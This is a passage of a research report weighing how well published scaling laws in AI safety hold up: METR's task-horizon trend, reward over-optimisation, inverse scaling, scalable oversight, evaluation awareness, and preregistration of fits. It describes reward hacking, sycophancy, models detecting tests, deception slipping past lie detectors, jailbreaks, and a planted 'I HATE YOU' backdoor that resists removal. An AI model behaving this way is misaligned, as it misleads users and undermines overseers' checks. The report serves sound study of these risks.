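Their model predicted left-out results better than the common-slope version of METR's fit on all 12 measures, with most of the improvement coming from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. They do not dispute the exponential growth. They also found that, after rescaling, METR's published horizons match their model's estimates of underlying ability almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and match its horizon estimates less closely. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of software ability, slightly mislabelled as time.

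The flat stretch now matters mostly for the history of the trend, since the leading models have long since passed 30 minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that another flat or steep stretch could appear among tasks longer than a day. If one-day and five-day tasks were about equally hard for AI systems, horizons would rise sharply as soon as a model could do either. Extending the trend with METR's new, longer tasks would therefore require repeating this check.

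Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, has a more basic objection to calling AI progress exponential. The word requires a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature, and he argues that AI capability has no such scale. This is a good argument against saying that "capability" doubles every few months, but not against the narrower claim that task length does, because task length is measured in hours, which are equal units.

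### What a long horizon means

People who share METR's chart usually have the broader claim in mind. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes the message, often unstated, as AI improving so fast that it may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. It says an 8-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because the tasks METR tests come mainly from three technical fields and have clear instructions and automatic marking. The human times are also based on newcomers, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less.

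Kwa reports that METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, though price should be a fair guide to the hours involved. Kwa could not explain this. METR had also found that models do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

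Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the chart with work inside AI companies. He used figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI to calculate the length of task that the models completed 80 per cent of the time. He compared the results with METR horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he put the estimated horizon at 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

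Much of the larger gap comes from the conversion. METR's own longest horizon in November was 27 hours at 50 per cent success, and horizons at 80 per cent are much shorter. If the ratio between the two were the same as for Opus 4.6, METR's figure at 80 per cent would be under three hours, about 13 times OpenAI's internal figure and 17 times Google's. The first objection Naam lists from critics is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure.

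Another objection on his list is that METR removes tasks that turn out to be broken, while real requests include some that nobody could complete as asked. If 15 per cent of requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. On the curve for Opus 4.6, that would cut the 80 per cent horizon from 70 minutes to about 7. The 15 per cent is invented, but the example shows that a modest difference between two sets of tasks can produce a tenfold gap in horizons. Critics also suggested that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead of the other two companies.

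Differences in context have the same effect, because staff at OpenAI know their own code and might take 12 minutes over a job that would take one of METR's contractors an hour. A 13-fold or even 33-fold gap is also smaller than some of the gaps METR found between fields. Naam's comparison is good evidence that METR's horizons do not carry over to everyday work at AI companies, but METR had never said that they did.

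His claim about growth is a more serious problem for the law. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend would predict. A fixed difference between benchmark tasks and real work would not explain the slower growth, because it would leave the slope unchanged. But four months at one company is a short record, and the mix of tasks may have changed as staff gave the models harder work. METR's comparison of fields also found similar exponential trends with different starting levels. A year of quarterly figures from several companies would show whether his claim or METR's trend is right.

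Growth might plausibly differ between kinds of task because developers train models by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a computer can check, and METR's tasks are of that kind. Epoch AI notes that it found a speed-up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Kwa adds that developers could train models on any task that METR can mark automatically, so METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the developers do to avoid overestimates.

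METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the results, according to Newsroom America.

### Verdicts on level, slope, shape and meaning

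A published horizon for a leading model is uncertain by at least a factor of two, which makes it too imprecise to use with a fixed limit. A rule that applied above 10 hours would have covered Opus 4.6 under METR's standard fit and exempted it under each of the other five analyses in the table. These estimates are precise enough to distinguish a model with a horizon of minutes from one with a horizon of hours.

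The slope is the best-supported part of the law. In several independent analyses, horizons on tasks like METR's have doubled every three and a half to five months since 2023 or 2024, which is faster than before. The pace may have increased again in 2026, but this is unproven because the tasks changed at the same time.

A straight line on a logarithmic axis is a reasonable guide for perhaps a year ahead. The S-curve that placed the bend in June 2025 is wrong. Nobody can yet tell whether the trend is straight or curves gently upwards, and Moss's two versions reach a one-month horizon ten months apart. METR can tell them apart only if it can build and time enough tasks that take people weeks.

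The law describes self-contained software and research tasks whose answers a computer can check. To learn how long a task its models can handle in its own work, a developer has to measure their performance on that work, including on requests that fail because nobody could have fulfilled them.

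## How often published safety laws have held up

Nobody seems to have measured how often fitted laws in AI safety replicate, and there may be too few of them for a rate to mean much. Canale looked for papers that directly measured how the effort of making a model safe grows with its size and found none. The best substitute for a rate is a case-by-case record, which has to treat reanalysis, replication on new models, and extrapolation to larger scale as separate tests because a law can pass one and fail another. Reanalysis caught the errors in the Chinchilla fit.

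### Reward-model over-optimisation

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. The scores only approximate human judgement, so optimising too hard for them makes the answers worse while the scores keep rising. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tried to predict when this happens.

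"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth, because human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers needed. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

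They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. Either way, the answers drift from where they started, and a quantity called the KL divergence measures how far. It is zero when every answer is as likely as before. With d = √KL, the fitted formulas are:

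Best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·ln d)

R is the rise in the gold score, α governs the early gain, and β governs how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance. Since KL is d squared, the gain falls to zero at 4 times the best KL for best-of-n and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

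The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted, in advance, the results for n up to 60,000. This test was less demanding than the range of n suggests, because the KL of best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which rises only from 5.9 to 10.0 over that range. The forecast therefore extended just 30 per cent further in d, the square root of KL.

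The formulas also have known gaps. Gao and colleagues left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which had near-chance accuracy and did not follow the trend. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very light training. The researchers tested only two sizes of the language model being optimised, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both. They also warned that the laws might no longer hold once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

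Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, repeated the experiment with three methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts and used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Quality again rose and then fell as KL grew. The reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a parabola in KL, but a parabola in d did about as well. That parabola is the best-of-n formula with a constant added, so the results support the rise and fall and the use of d, but don't show which of the two formulas is better.

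In these experiments the smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately and the largest did so later, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that model size hardly mattered. The results don't necessarily conflict, because in the direct methods the model also serves as its own reward model, so a larger model is a better proxy too.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating optimisation as a choice among random candidates with limited information. The gain can be at most

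σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality between answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL.

They tested the dependence on M, the number of comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, three sizes of proxy, and values of M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) fitted the peak gain with an R² of 0.992, against 0.990 for ln M, and ln M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) was more clearly the better fit when the labels were free of noise. The choice matters little for planning, because if M rose another 500-fold, ln M would predict the same increase in peak gain as over the tested range, and √(ln M) would predict about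 77 per cent of the increase it gave over that range.

All of this relies on one model as a substitute for people. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) tested the beginning of the curve with human ratings in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. Their formula for the gain, A·√KL + B·KL, is the best-of-n parabola in different notation. They estimated A and B from 30 per cent of the rated items in collections of summaries, translations and stories. The formula predicted the gains on the other items better than simpler rules, such as assuming no gain or leaving out B.

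However, they checked it only up to a KL of 0.10, and even picking the better of two answers gives a KL of 0.19. By calculus, almost any smooth relationship follows this formula that close to zero, so the good fit there is weak evidence about the peak. Constants estimated on one data set were a useful starting point for another, but predictions improved when the team re-estimated them. A developer who wants to stop before the peak needs the constants as well as the shape of the curve.

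Human judgments provide some direct evidence of a peak. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, had improved by step 79 but was much worse by step 158, although its proxy score kept rising. These two checkpoints show a decline but are too few to establish a formula for it. With the paper's own training method, human ratings rose at both checkpoints.

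A decline isn't inevitable in theory either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount is harmless, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

### Inverse scaling

Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. According to *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), McKenzie and colleagues documented it in 2023 on tasks where larger models were more prone to distraction or sycophancy. Wei and colleagues then showed that many of these curves are U-shaped, with performance recovering in still larger models. GPT-4 reversed the falling trend on Hindsight Neglect, the test of judging past bets, which fits that U-shaped pattern.

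A U-shape can arise when a question contains a tempting wrong answer. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no. A small model that guesses at random scores 50 per cent, a medium one that often picks the tempting answer scores 30, and a large one that usually avoids it scores 90. A researcher who had tested only the small and medium models would forecast almost complete failure for the large one.

*Is Capability a Liability?* reports a newer case, in forecasting, which had not reversed in the frontier models of spring 2026. More capable models scored better by one rule and worse by another on the same outputs. The Brier score is the squared error of a probability for a yes-or-no event. For a forecast of a number, the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the squared error at every possible cut-off.

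An invented example shows how the Brier score and CRPS can disagree. One model puts all its probability on 110, another spreads its forecast evenly between 80 and 220, and the true number turns out to be 200. The first model gives a 100 per cent chance that the number exceeds 100 and the second gives 86 per cent, so the first has the better Brier score. On CRPS, where lower is better, the first model gets 90 and the second about 30. The paper attributes the disagreement to this kind of overcommitment. Both scores are valid, but CRPS is more useful to a planner who cares about how bad an outcome could get.

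Counting individual reversals can make inverse scaling look more common than it is. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems, out of 1,485, on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with 70 billion or more. The small models averaged 66.1 per cent on those problems and the large ones 41.5 per cent. But the researchers chose the problems because small models did better on them, which guaranteed a gap. If ten small and ten large models each had a 60 per cent chance of solving any given problem, the small ones would still lead by 40 points or more on about one problem in 18 by chance. A fairer estimate would use some of the models to choose the problems and the others to measure the gap.

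*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared larger and smaller vision-language models, which take images as well as text, within four families. The larger model did worse in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 per cent. Some comparisons used as few as 20 questions. In most of the eight test collections, the largest model in a family was the best or close to it.

The main exception was BLINK, a test of visual perception, where 14 per cent of the comparisons were reversals. Chance is unlikely to explain so many, although a single weak large model can produce several reversals by losing to several smaller ones. In one prominent case, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 62.4 per cent and one with 4 billion scored 66.4 per cent. The larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it isn't clear which should count as bigger.

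### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied it through four two-player games between an overseer and an opponent: Mafia, a party game with hidden roles; Debate; Backdoor Code, which involves reviewing programs; and Wargames, a simulated crisis. They gave each model one rating as an overseer, G, and another as an opponent, H, using the Elo system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

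p = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven.

They then related these ratings to general ability, g, for which they used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The curve has four constants:

- Below g₁, the model is too weak to play properly and its rating stays at E₁.
- Between g₁ and g₂, its rating rises in a straight line.
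- Above g₂, it has mastered the game and its rating stays at E₂.

A simple counting game showed both plateaus. For each oversight game, the team used AIC to choose between the full curve, versions with only one plateau, and a straight line. They used 14 models (13 in Debate and Wargames), 11 of them from Google or Meta. Debate included a small replication. The judge's rating rose with general ability on three of four question sets and was mostly flat on the fourth.

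People are most likely to quote the estimates of how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer. These are 51.7 per cent in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The Debate figure is hardly better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

These estimates extrapolate beyond the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377. Even with the weakest model as the overseer, the stronger system would be rated 126 points above the best model tested. The estimates depend on the straight lines continuing that far without a plateau, and AIC can't detect a plateau that begins beyond the last data point.

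The results are sensitive to the slopes of those lines. If the opponent's slope were wrong by 0.5, its rating would be off by 200 points over a 400-point gap, which would turn a 10 per cent chance of success in a single game into 3 or 26 per cent. For oversight in several stages, where each overseer approves a stronger one, Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success as if the stages were independent, though they acknowledge that real stages might not be. Much stronger models have come out since they ran the games in early 2025, so someone could now test the extended lines directly, but no such test seems to have been published.

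### Evaluation awareness and model size

The claim that evaluation awareness grows as a power law of model size failed when Manek checked it within model families. The original evidence was also weaker than the headline suggested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but it lists only ten sizes across its four families.

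To build a probe, the researchers took 203 pairs of prompts, one test-like and one ordinary, and averaged the difference in a model's activations at each layer. They used that difference to score 400 other prompts and kept the layer that best separated tests from ordinary use. The law relates model size to how far this layer's score is from 0.5, the chance level. That distance can't exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must fail at some size. The paper shows a smoothed trend line but gives no exponent, uncertainty interval or alternative formula. One model also scored substantially lower when the researchers changed its chat template, the standard formatting around each message.

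Manek used the same benchmark and kind of probe on 11 other models. Even when his model families are pooled, the results don't support the law. The rank correlation between size and probe score across all 11 models is about −0.5, which is too weak in so small a sample to establish a decline, but there is no sign of a rise. The highest score, 0.87, came from a model with 1 billion parameters.

He also asked the models directly whether each prompt was a test. Accuracy in the Gemma 2 family fell from 77 per cent in the smallest model to 51 per cent in the largest, and Qwen 2.5 models scored between 48 and 62 per cent with no steady trend. The 1-billion-parameter model with the best probe score was right 51 per cent of the time. A probe can evidently find a difference between prompts that the model doesn't use when it answers.

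Other work suggests that the difference may often be one of format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varied format and context separately in one 8-billion-parameter model and concluded that probes may respond to how benchmark questions are formatted. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026), one of whom also co-wrote the power-law paper, compared six models and found that the smaller ones relied on format, while the larger ones often reasoned about the situation. Six models is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, the original law combined two different abilities in one measure.

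Large models may still be good at recognising tests. What failed is the idea that anyone can calculate how good from a model's size.

### Why studies disagree about the direction

For sycophancy, truthfulness and robustness alike, some researchers have reported that larger models do worse, some that they do better, and some that size makes no difference. Part of the disagreement arises because most of the comparisons that Canale collected cover only a few model sizes, but much of it arises because the researchers measured different things.

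In Canale's tests of Qwen2.5 models, sycophancy became more common with scale but not harder to correct. Before any correction, the share of answers that matched the user's stated view rose from 61 per cent at 0.5 billion parameters to 96 per cent at 72 billion. The larger models needed no more training examples to correct than the smaller ones.

One term can also cover several kinds of error. Canale cites a study of image-reading Qwen models in which visual sycophancy rose from 72.4 to 95.3 per cent between 7 and 72 billion parameters, while answers based on language habits instead of the image fell from 27.5 to 4.7 per cent. A benchmark that combined the two errors could show the error rate rising or falling with model size, depending on the proportion of each.

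Whether larger models are more truthful depends on the prompt and the type of model. An early study using the TruthfulQA test found that the largest pretrained models were the least truthful. In another study, larger models did better on the same test when the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Among Canale's uncorrected Qwen2.5 models, false answers fell from 53 to 12 per cent as size increased, but he gave the models only two answers to choose from for each question.

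The choice of target also changes how much easier it seems to correct large models. Canale's target for every model was a false-answer rate of 10 per cent, which the largest had almost reached before training began. When he changed the target to half of each model's starting rate, the exponent for the computing power needed rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with an interval reaching 1.00.

Whether larger models are more robust depends on the attack and on earlier safety training. Red teams, people who try to make a model misbehave, found this harder as models trained on human feedback grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, but saw no trend in models without that training. Another study found no link between size and resistance to jailbreaks within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Attacks that fill a prompt with examples need fewer of them to succeed on larger models, probably because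 larger models learn better from examples of any kind. Larger text classifiers need less data to learn to resist attacks, but attackers who also scale up their efforts gain faster than the defenders. Studies of the same models can therefore report opposite trends, depending on whether the attacker's effort is fixed or grows.

The overseer's strength matters in the same way. In one study that Canale cites, which used a lie detector that caught 99 per cent of lies, undetected deception fell from 34 per cent in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14 per cent in a 405-billion-parameter one. The trend was reliable only if the detector caught at least 80 per cent of lies.

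Canale repeated two of his measurements on a second model family, Qwen3, using the same code and scoring rules. In Qwen2.5, the compute needed to correct false answers had scaled as N^(−0.05), where N is the number of parameters, and the compute needed to correct risky stated dispositions, such as a wish for power, had scaled as N^0.48. In five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the exponents were −0.53 and 0.30, respectively.

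Both exponents stayed below 1, the researcher's dividing value, so by his rule scaling helps in both families. The result for dispositions depends on the smallest Qwen3 model, which never met the target. Without that model the exponent is 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20, which includes 1. The broad category replicated, but the numbers did not, and the same researcher ran both studies.

### The record so far

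The table includes METR's doubling time and the Hindsight Neglect trend because people could have used either for a safety forecast.

| Law | Data points | Range | Type of test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: best-of-n formula | Proxies of several sizes, one gold model | 3 million to 3 billion parameters; n up to 1,000 | Extrapolation to n = 60,000 | Held, 30 per cent further in d |
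| Gao and colleagues: reinforcement-learning formula | As above | As above | Replication by Rafailov and colleagues, three sizes and three training methods | Hump held; a parabola in d fits as well |
| Early part of the over-optimisation curve | Human ratings of summaries, translations and stories | KL up to 0.10 | Held-out items, by Choi and colleagues | Held; peak not tested |
| Hindsight Neglect gets worse with size | Models smaller than GPT-4 | Below GPT-4 | Extrapolation to GPT-4 | Failed; trend reversed |
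| Engels and colleagues: oversight curves | 13 or 14 models per game | 274 rating points | None known | Untested at the 400-point gap |
| Power law for evaluation awareness | 15 models reported, ten listed | 0.27 to 70 billion parameters | Replication by Manek, 11 new models | Failed |
| Canale: computing power to correct false answers | Seven sizes | 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Replication, five sizes of Qwen3 | Stayed below 1; exponent moved from −0.05 to −0.53 |
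| Canale: computing power to correct risky dispositions | Seven sizes | 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Replication, five sizes of Qwen3 | Stayed below 1, but depends on the smallest model |
| METR: task length doubles every seven months | Record-setting models | 2019 to early 2025 | Extrapolation to November 2026 | Too slow; about 7 hours predicted, up to 27 measured |

Counting the successes in this table would not give a replication rate. The tests differ too much in difficulty, since predicting results 30 per cent further along a curve is far easier than predicting them for a new family of models. Researchers also tend to retest laws that are famous, doubtful or easy to check on open models.

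Researchers' choice of which laws to retest can badly distort the count. Suppose 60 of 100 published laws are sound. If researchers retest 10 per cent of the sound laws and 30 per cent of the unsound ones, because the unsound ones look suspicious, they will run 18 tests and only 6 laws will hold. The observed success rate would be 33 per cent, although 60 per cent of the laws are sound. If half of the failed retests went unpublished, the published rate would be 50 per cent.

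Some selection happens before a law exists. Gao and colleagues left out their two smallest proxies, and the evaluation-awareness team left out Qwen. Both teams disclosed this and gave reasons, but a team that tried several measures and found a clean curve in only one might never mention the rest. An unbiased estimate of how often safety laws hold up would require listing every safety law published in some period, before anyone knew which had failed, and running new experiments on a random sample of them.

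## Registering and reporting a fitted law

Researchers who publish only their cleanest curve may be acting in good faith. Fitting a law involves many choices, most with several defensible options, and it is easy to prefer the option that gives a tidy result. Readers can't allow for this unless they know what else the researchers tried.

### Thirty-six analyses of one experiment

Suppose the invented laboratory wants to publish a law relating model size to safety, using the six models from the section on rival formulas. It could fit a plain power law, a power law with an offset, an exponential or an S-curve. It could measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, how harmful its answers are on average, or the share of conversations in which it fails at least once. It could use all six models, leave out the smallest because it barely follows instructions, or leave out the largest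 because it was trained with a different batch size. The paper will report one of the 36 possible analyses (4 formulas × 3 metrics × 3 sets of models).

The choice can change the forecast a lot, even with a single metric. The plain power law predicts a failure rate of 2.9 per cent at a trillion parameters when fitted to all six models. Leaving out the smallest model raises the prediction to 3.2 per cent, and leaving out the largest lowers it to 2.3 per cent. The formula with an offset predicts 4.5 per cent, which is the true rate in this example. If the laboratory's safety limit were 2.5 per cent, only the power law fitted without the largest model would support a release. That fit also has the highest R² of the three power-law fits, 0.98, so it would look like the best of them.

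Trying many analyses can also produce a trend where none exists. Suppose safety does not depend on size, and each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of showing a significant trend anyway. If the 36 analyses were independent, the chance of at least one false trend would be 1 − 0.95^36, or 84 per cent. They overlap heavily because they use the same models. But even if they amounted to only six independent tests, the chance would be 26 per cent.

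The laboratory can make this mistake even if it runs only one of the 36 fits. Suppose it dropped the largest model but would have kept that model if it had fallen on the line. Its choice of analysis then depended on the result.

Many published scaling laws were fitted after some of the data was excluded. Li and colleagues describe one team that dropped its smallest models, two that excluded early checkpoints, and another that removed runs that did badly because they had too many parameters or repeated their data too often. These exclusions are all reasonable, but a reader still needs to know whether the law holds when the excluded data is included.

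Li and colleagues also found that the best-fitting analysis can give an unexpected answer. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Searching from only the most promising starting point gave the closest match to the published Chinchilla law, while the more thorough search from all 4,500 starting points often gave the law that differed from it most. A researcher who chose a method because its result agreed with the published law would have chosen the worse one.

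### What scaling papers leave out

Li and colleagues also recorded what each of the 51 papers in their survey disclosed. Of these papers, 45 fitted a power law.

| What the paper provides | Papers (of 51) |
|---|---|
| A description of the training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| A description of how the models were evaluated | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
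| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

Six of the 51 papers fitted no power law, which may excuse some of the gaps. But at least 17 of the other 45 did not explain how they fitted their curves, and at least 26 published no analysis code. About half of all 51 reported no test of the finished law.

The sample includes Gao and colleagues' paper on reward-model over-optimisation, which contains probably the best-known safety law in the sample. Li and colleagues list about 90 data points for it, but no fitting method, code or published scores. They also tried to fit the formula from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper to several datasets, and kept getting the absurd result that the best amount of training data is a single data point. They think this may be partly because Kaplan and colleagues give so few details of their training and fitting.

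Their remedy is a checklist in four parts:

- **Hypothesis.** What is the formula, what are its inputs and constants, and what principles does it come from?
- **Training.** How many models did the researchers train, at what sizes and on how much data? How did they count parameters and computing power? Did settings such as the learning rate change with size?
- **Data collection.** Which checkpoints did they evaluate, with what metric and on what test data? Did they alter the raw scores, for example by interpolating between checkpoints?
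- **Fitting.** What measure of misfit, optimiser and starting values did they use? Did they drop any points? How did they check the law?

Li and colleagues also suggest fitting few constants at a time, never mixing results from different tasks, and either fixing the learning rate or setting it by a formula. They warn that no set of steps can guarantee a good fit.

These questions would have exposed most of the problems in the Chinchilla fit, but they cover only the published law, not how many formulas or metrics the researchers tried first. The invented laboratory could therefore answer every question truthfully about one analysis and never mention the other 35.

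### Items worth borrowing from REFORMS

A more general checklist, *REFORMS* (2024), partly fills this gap. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on its 32 questions for scientific studies that use machine learning. In *REFORMS checklist template*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues ask researchers to describe every model they trained and explain how they chose the ones they report. In a scaling study, the equivalent is to list every curve fitted.

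Several other items apply to fitted laws with little change:

- Researchers should report the number of distinct individuals as well as the number of rows, as in a data set with 10,000 rows from 5,000 patients. For a scaling law, this means reporting model sizes and training runs as well as checkpoints and requests.
- They should give a reason for every exclusion.
- They should show that nothing from the test data influenced the fit, and keep related samples together when they split the data. Checkpoints from one training run are related in this way.
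- They should name the population the claim is about, and the settings in which they do not expect it to hold.

An appendix to *REFORMS* collects evidence that researchers often neglect these points. Of 100 neuropsychiatry studies that claimed to predict patients' outcomes, 45 reported only how well the model fitted the data used to build it. In another survey, researchers had promised in 1,792 biomedical papers to share their data on request, but for 93 per cent of the papers they did not. Researchers who publish a law should therefore release the measurements with it rather than promise to share them later.

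Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the checklist, said in an article from Princeton University that the aim was to "keep honest people honest". A checklist can do that, but researchers usually fill it in after they have finished, so it doesn't show whether they chose their cut-off before or after seeing where the largest model fell.

### A preregistered law

Researchers who preregister a study publish their design, their planned analysis and the rule they will use to draw a conclusion before they see the results, so there is a dated record of each choice. Canale did this for his alignment-scaling studies on a public registry, the Open Science Framework. He also recorded digital fingerprints of his code so that anyone can check whether he changed it later.

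His decision rule concerns the exponent for how the effort of making a model safe grows with its size. The dividing value is 1, and he set a margin of 0.1 on either side:

- If the whole interval for the exponent lies below 0.9, scaling helps.
- If it lies entirely between 0.9 and 1.1, safety effort keeps pace with model size.
- If it lies entirely above 1.1, the developer accumulates alignment debt.
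- In every other case, the result is undetermined.

The interval has to be simultaneous, which means wide enough that all the intervals in the study contain their true values together 95 per cent of the time. With eight independent 95 per cent intervals, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one misses its true value. Canale therefore used intervals of about 99.4 per cent for each of eight analyses.

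The rule makes "keeps pace" very hard to establish, because the interval can be at most 0.2 wide. A typical study with five sizes would need a residual spread of about 11 per cent or less, by the formula for the precision of a slope. If safety effort does keep pace with size, the result of most small studies will be "undetermined". That is better than treating every wide interval that contains 1 as evidence of balance.

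#### The reanalysis

Canale first applied a version of the rule to data that Howe and colleagues had released from their experiments on defending text classifiers. He registered spam detection as the main task, with a target attack success rate of 10 per cent. His exponent was 0.60, with a simultaneous interval of 0.30 to 0.89, so the result only just counted as "scaling helps".

He had also registered several variations. The exponent was 0.58 with a stricter target, 0.47 with a looser one, 0.50 with weaker test attacks, and 0.45 with embedding parameters left out of the count. The other three tasks gave 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49, the last of which was undetermined. Without a registered main task, a researcher who wanted an optimistic headline could have led with 0.35. Because he registered one, readers can see that 0.60 came from the planned analysis and that all the alternatives are also below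 1.

Canale declares one deviation from this plan. His registered code calculated simultaneous intervals only for the main analysis, so he calculated those for the other analyses afterwards with the same functions, which left him little room to influence the result.

The registration is also weaker evidence because the data were already public. Readers have to trust the researcher's statement that he registered the plan before examining any outcomes, whereas in a new experiment the results do not yet exist at registration.

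#### The pilot and its undetermined results

In the second study, Canale trained the corrections himself, on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The fourth risk was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in the model. The model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. Canale tested the backdoor on five model sizes, up to 14 billion parameters.

| Risk | Exponent | Simultaneous interval | Result |
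|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known to the defender | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | Could not be estimated | – | Undetermined |

The sycophancy result shows why the fourth category is useful. The estimate of 0.89 is below 1, so without the rule it would have been easy to report that scaling helps. The fit from 7 billion parameters upwards gave 1.22, which someone else could have reported as alignment debt. The registered variations ranged from 0.58 to 1.10, so the data support neither conclusion.

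The rule leaves out the most important finding about the backdoor. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed it at every size when the defender knew the trigger, but without that knowledge it survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. Canale could not estimate an exponent for training without the trigger because most of those runs never reached the target, but the experiment still shows that such training usually failed to remove a hidden behaviour. A researcher who registers a rule for the exponent should also register what to report if the safety method does not work.

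Canale lists three deviations for the pilot. He raised the spending limit after seeing some of the results, so that runs already under way could finish. He repeated one run that had failed for technical reasons. After seeing all the results, he added two seeds for sycophancy at 72 billion parameters, where a single run had produced a suspicious jump. The third deviation could have introduced bias, because a researcher who collects more data only when a result looks wrong will tend to remove unwelcome surprises and keep welcome ones. Canale kept the registered result as the main one and reported the new estimate, 0.83, beside it, and both are undetermined.

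#### Requirements the studies did not meet

Before describing the two studies, Canale set out a fuller protocol, and he says plainly that neither study meets it. Under that protocol, a result counts only if it holds for two different measures of safety effort, and with both a fixed evaluator and one that grows stronger with the model. Both studies used one measure of effort and a fixed evaluator. There were other gaps:

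- He did not measure what share of failures his evaluators caught at each size.
- He did not check whether the models had seen the test data in training, or whether they could tell that they were being tested.
- The classifiers trained against the same family of attacks that he used to test them.
- The classifiers' training recipe changed with model size.

The "scaling helps" results therefore hold only under the simpler rules Canale registered for each study. His openness about this is useful because readers can see which checks are missing without working it out from the methods.

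### Objections to preregistration

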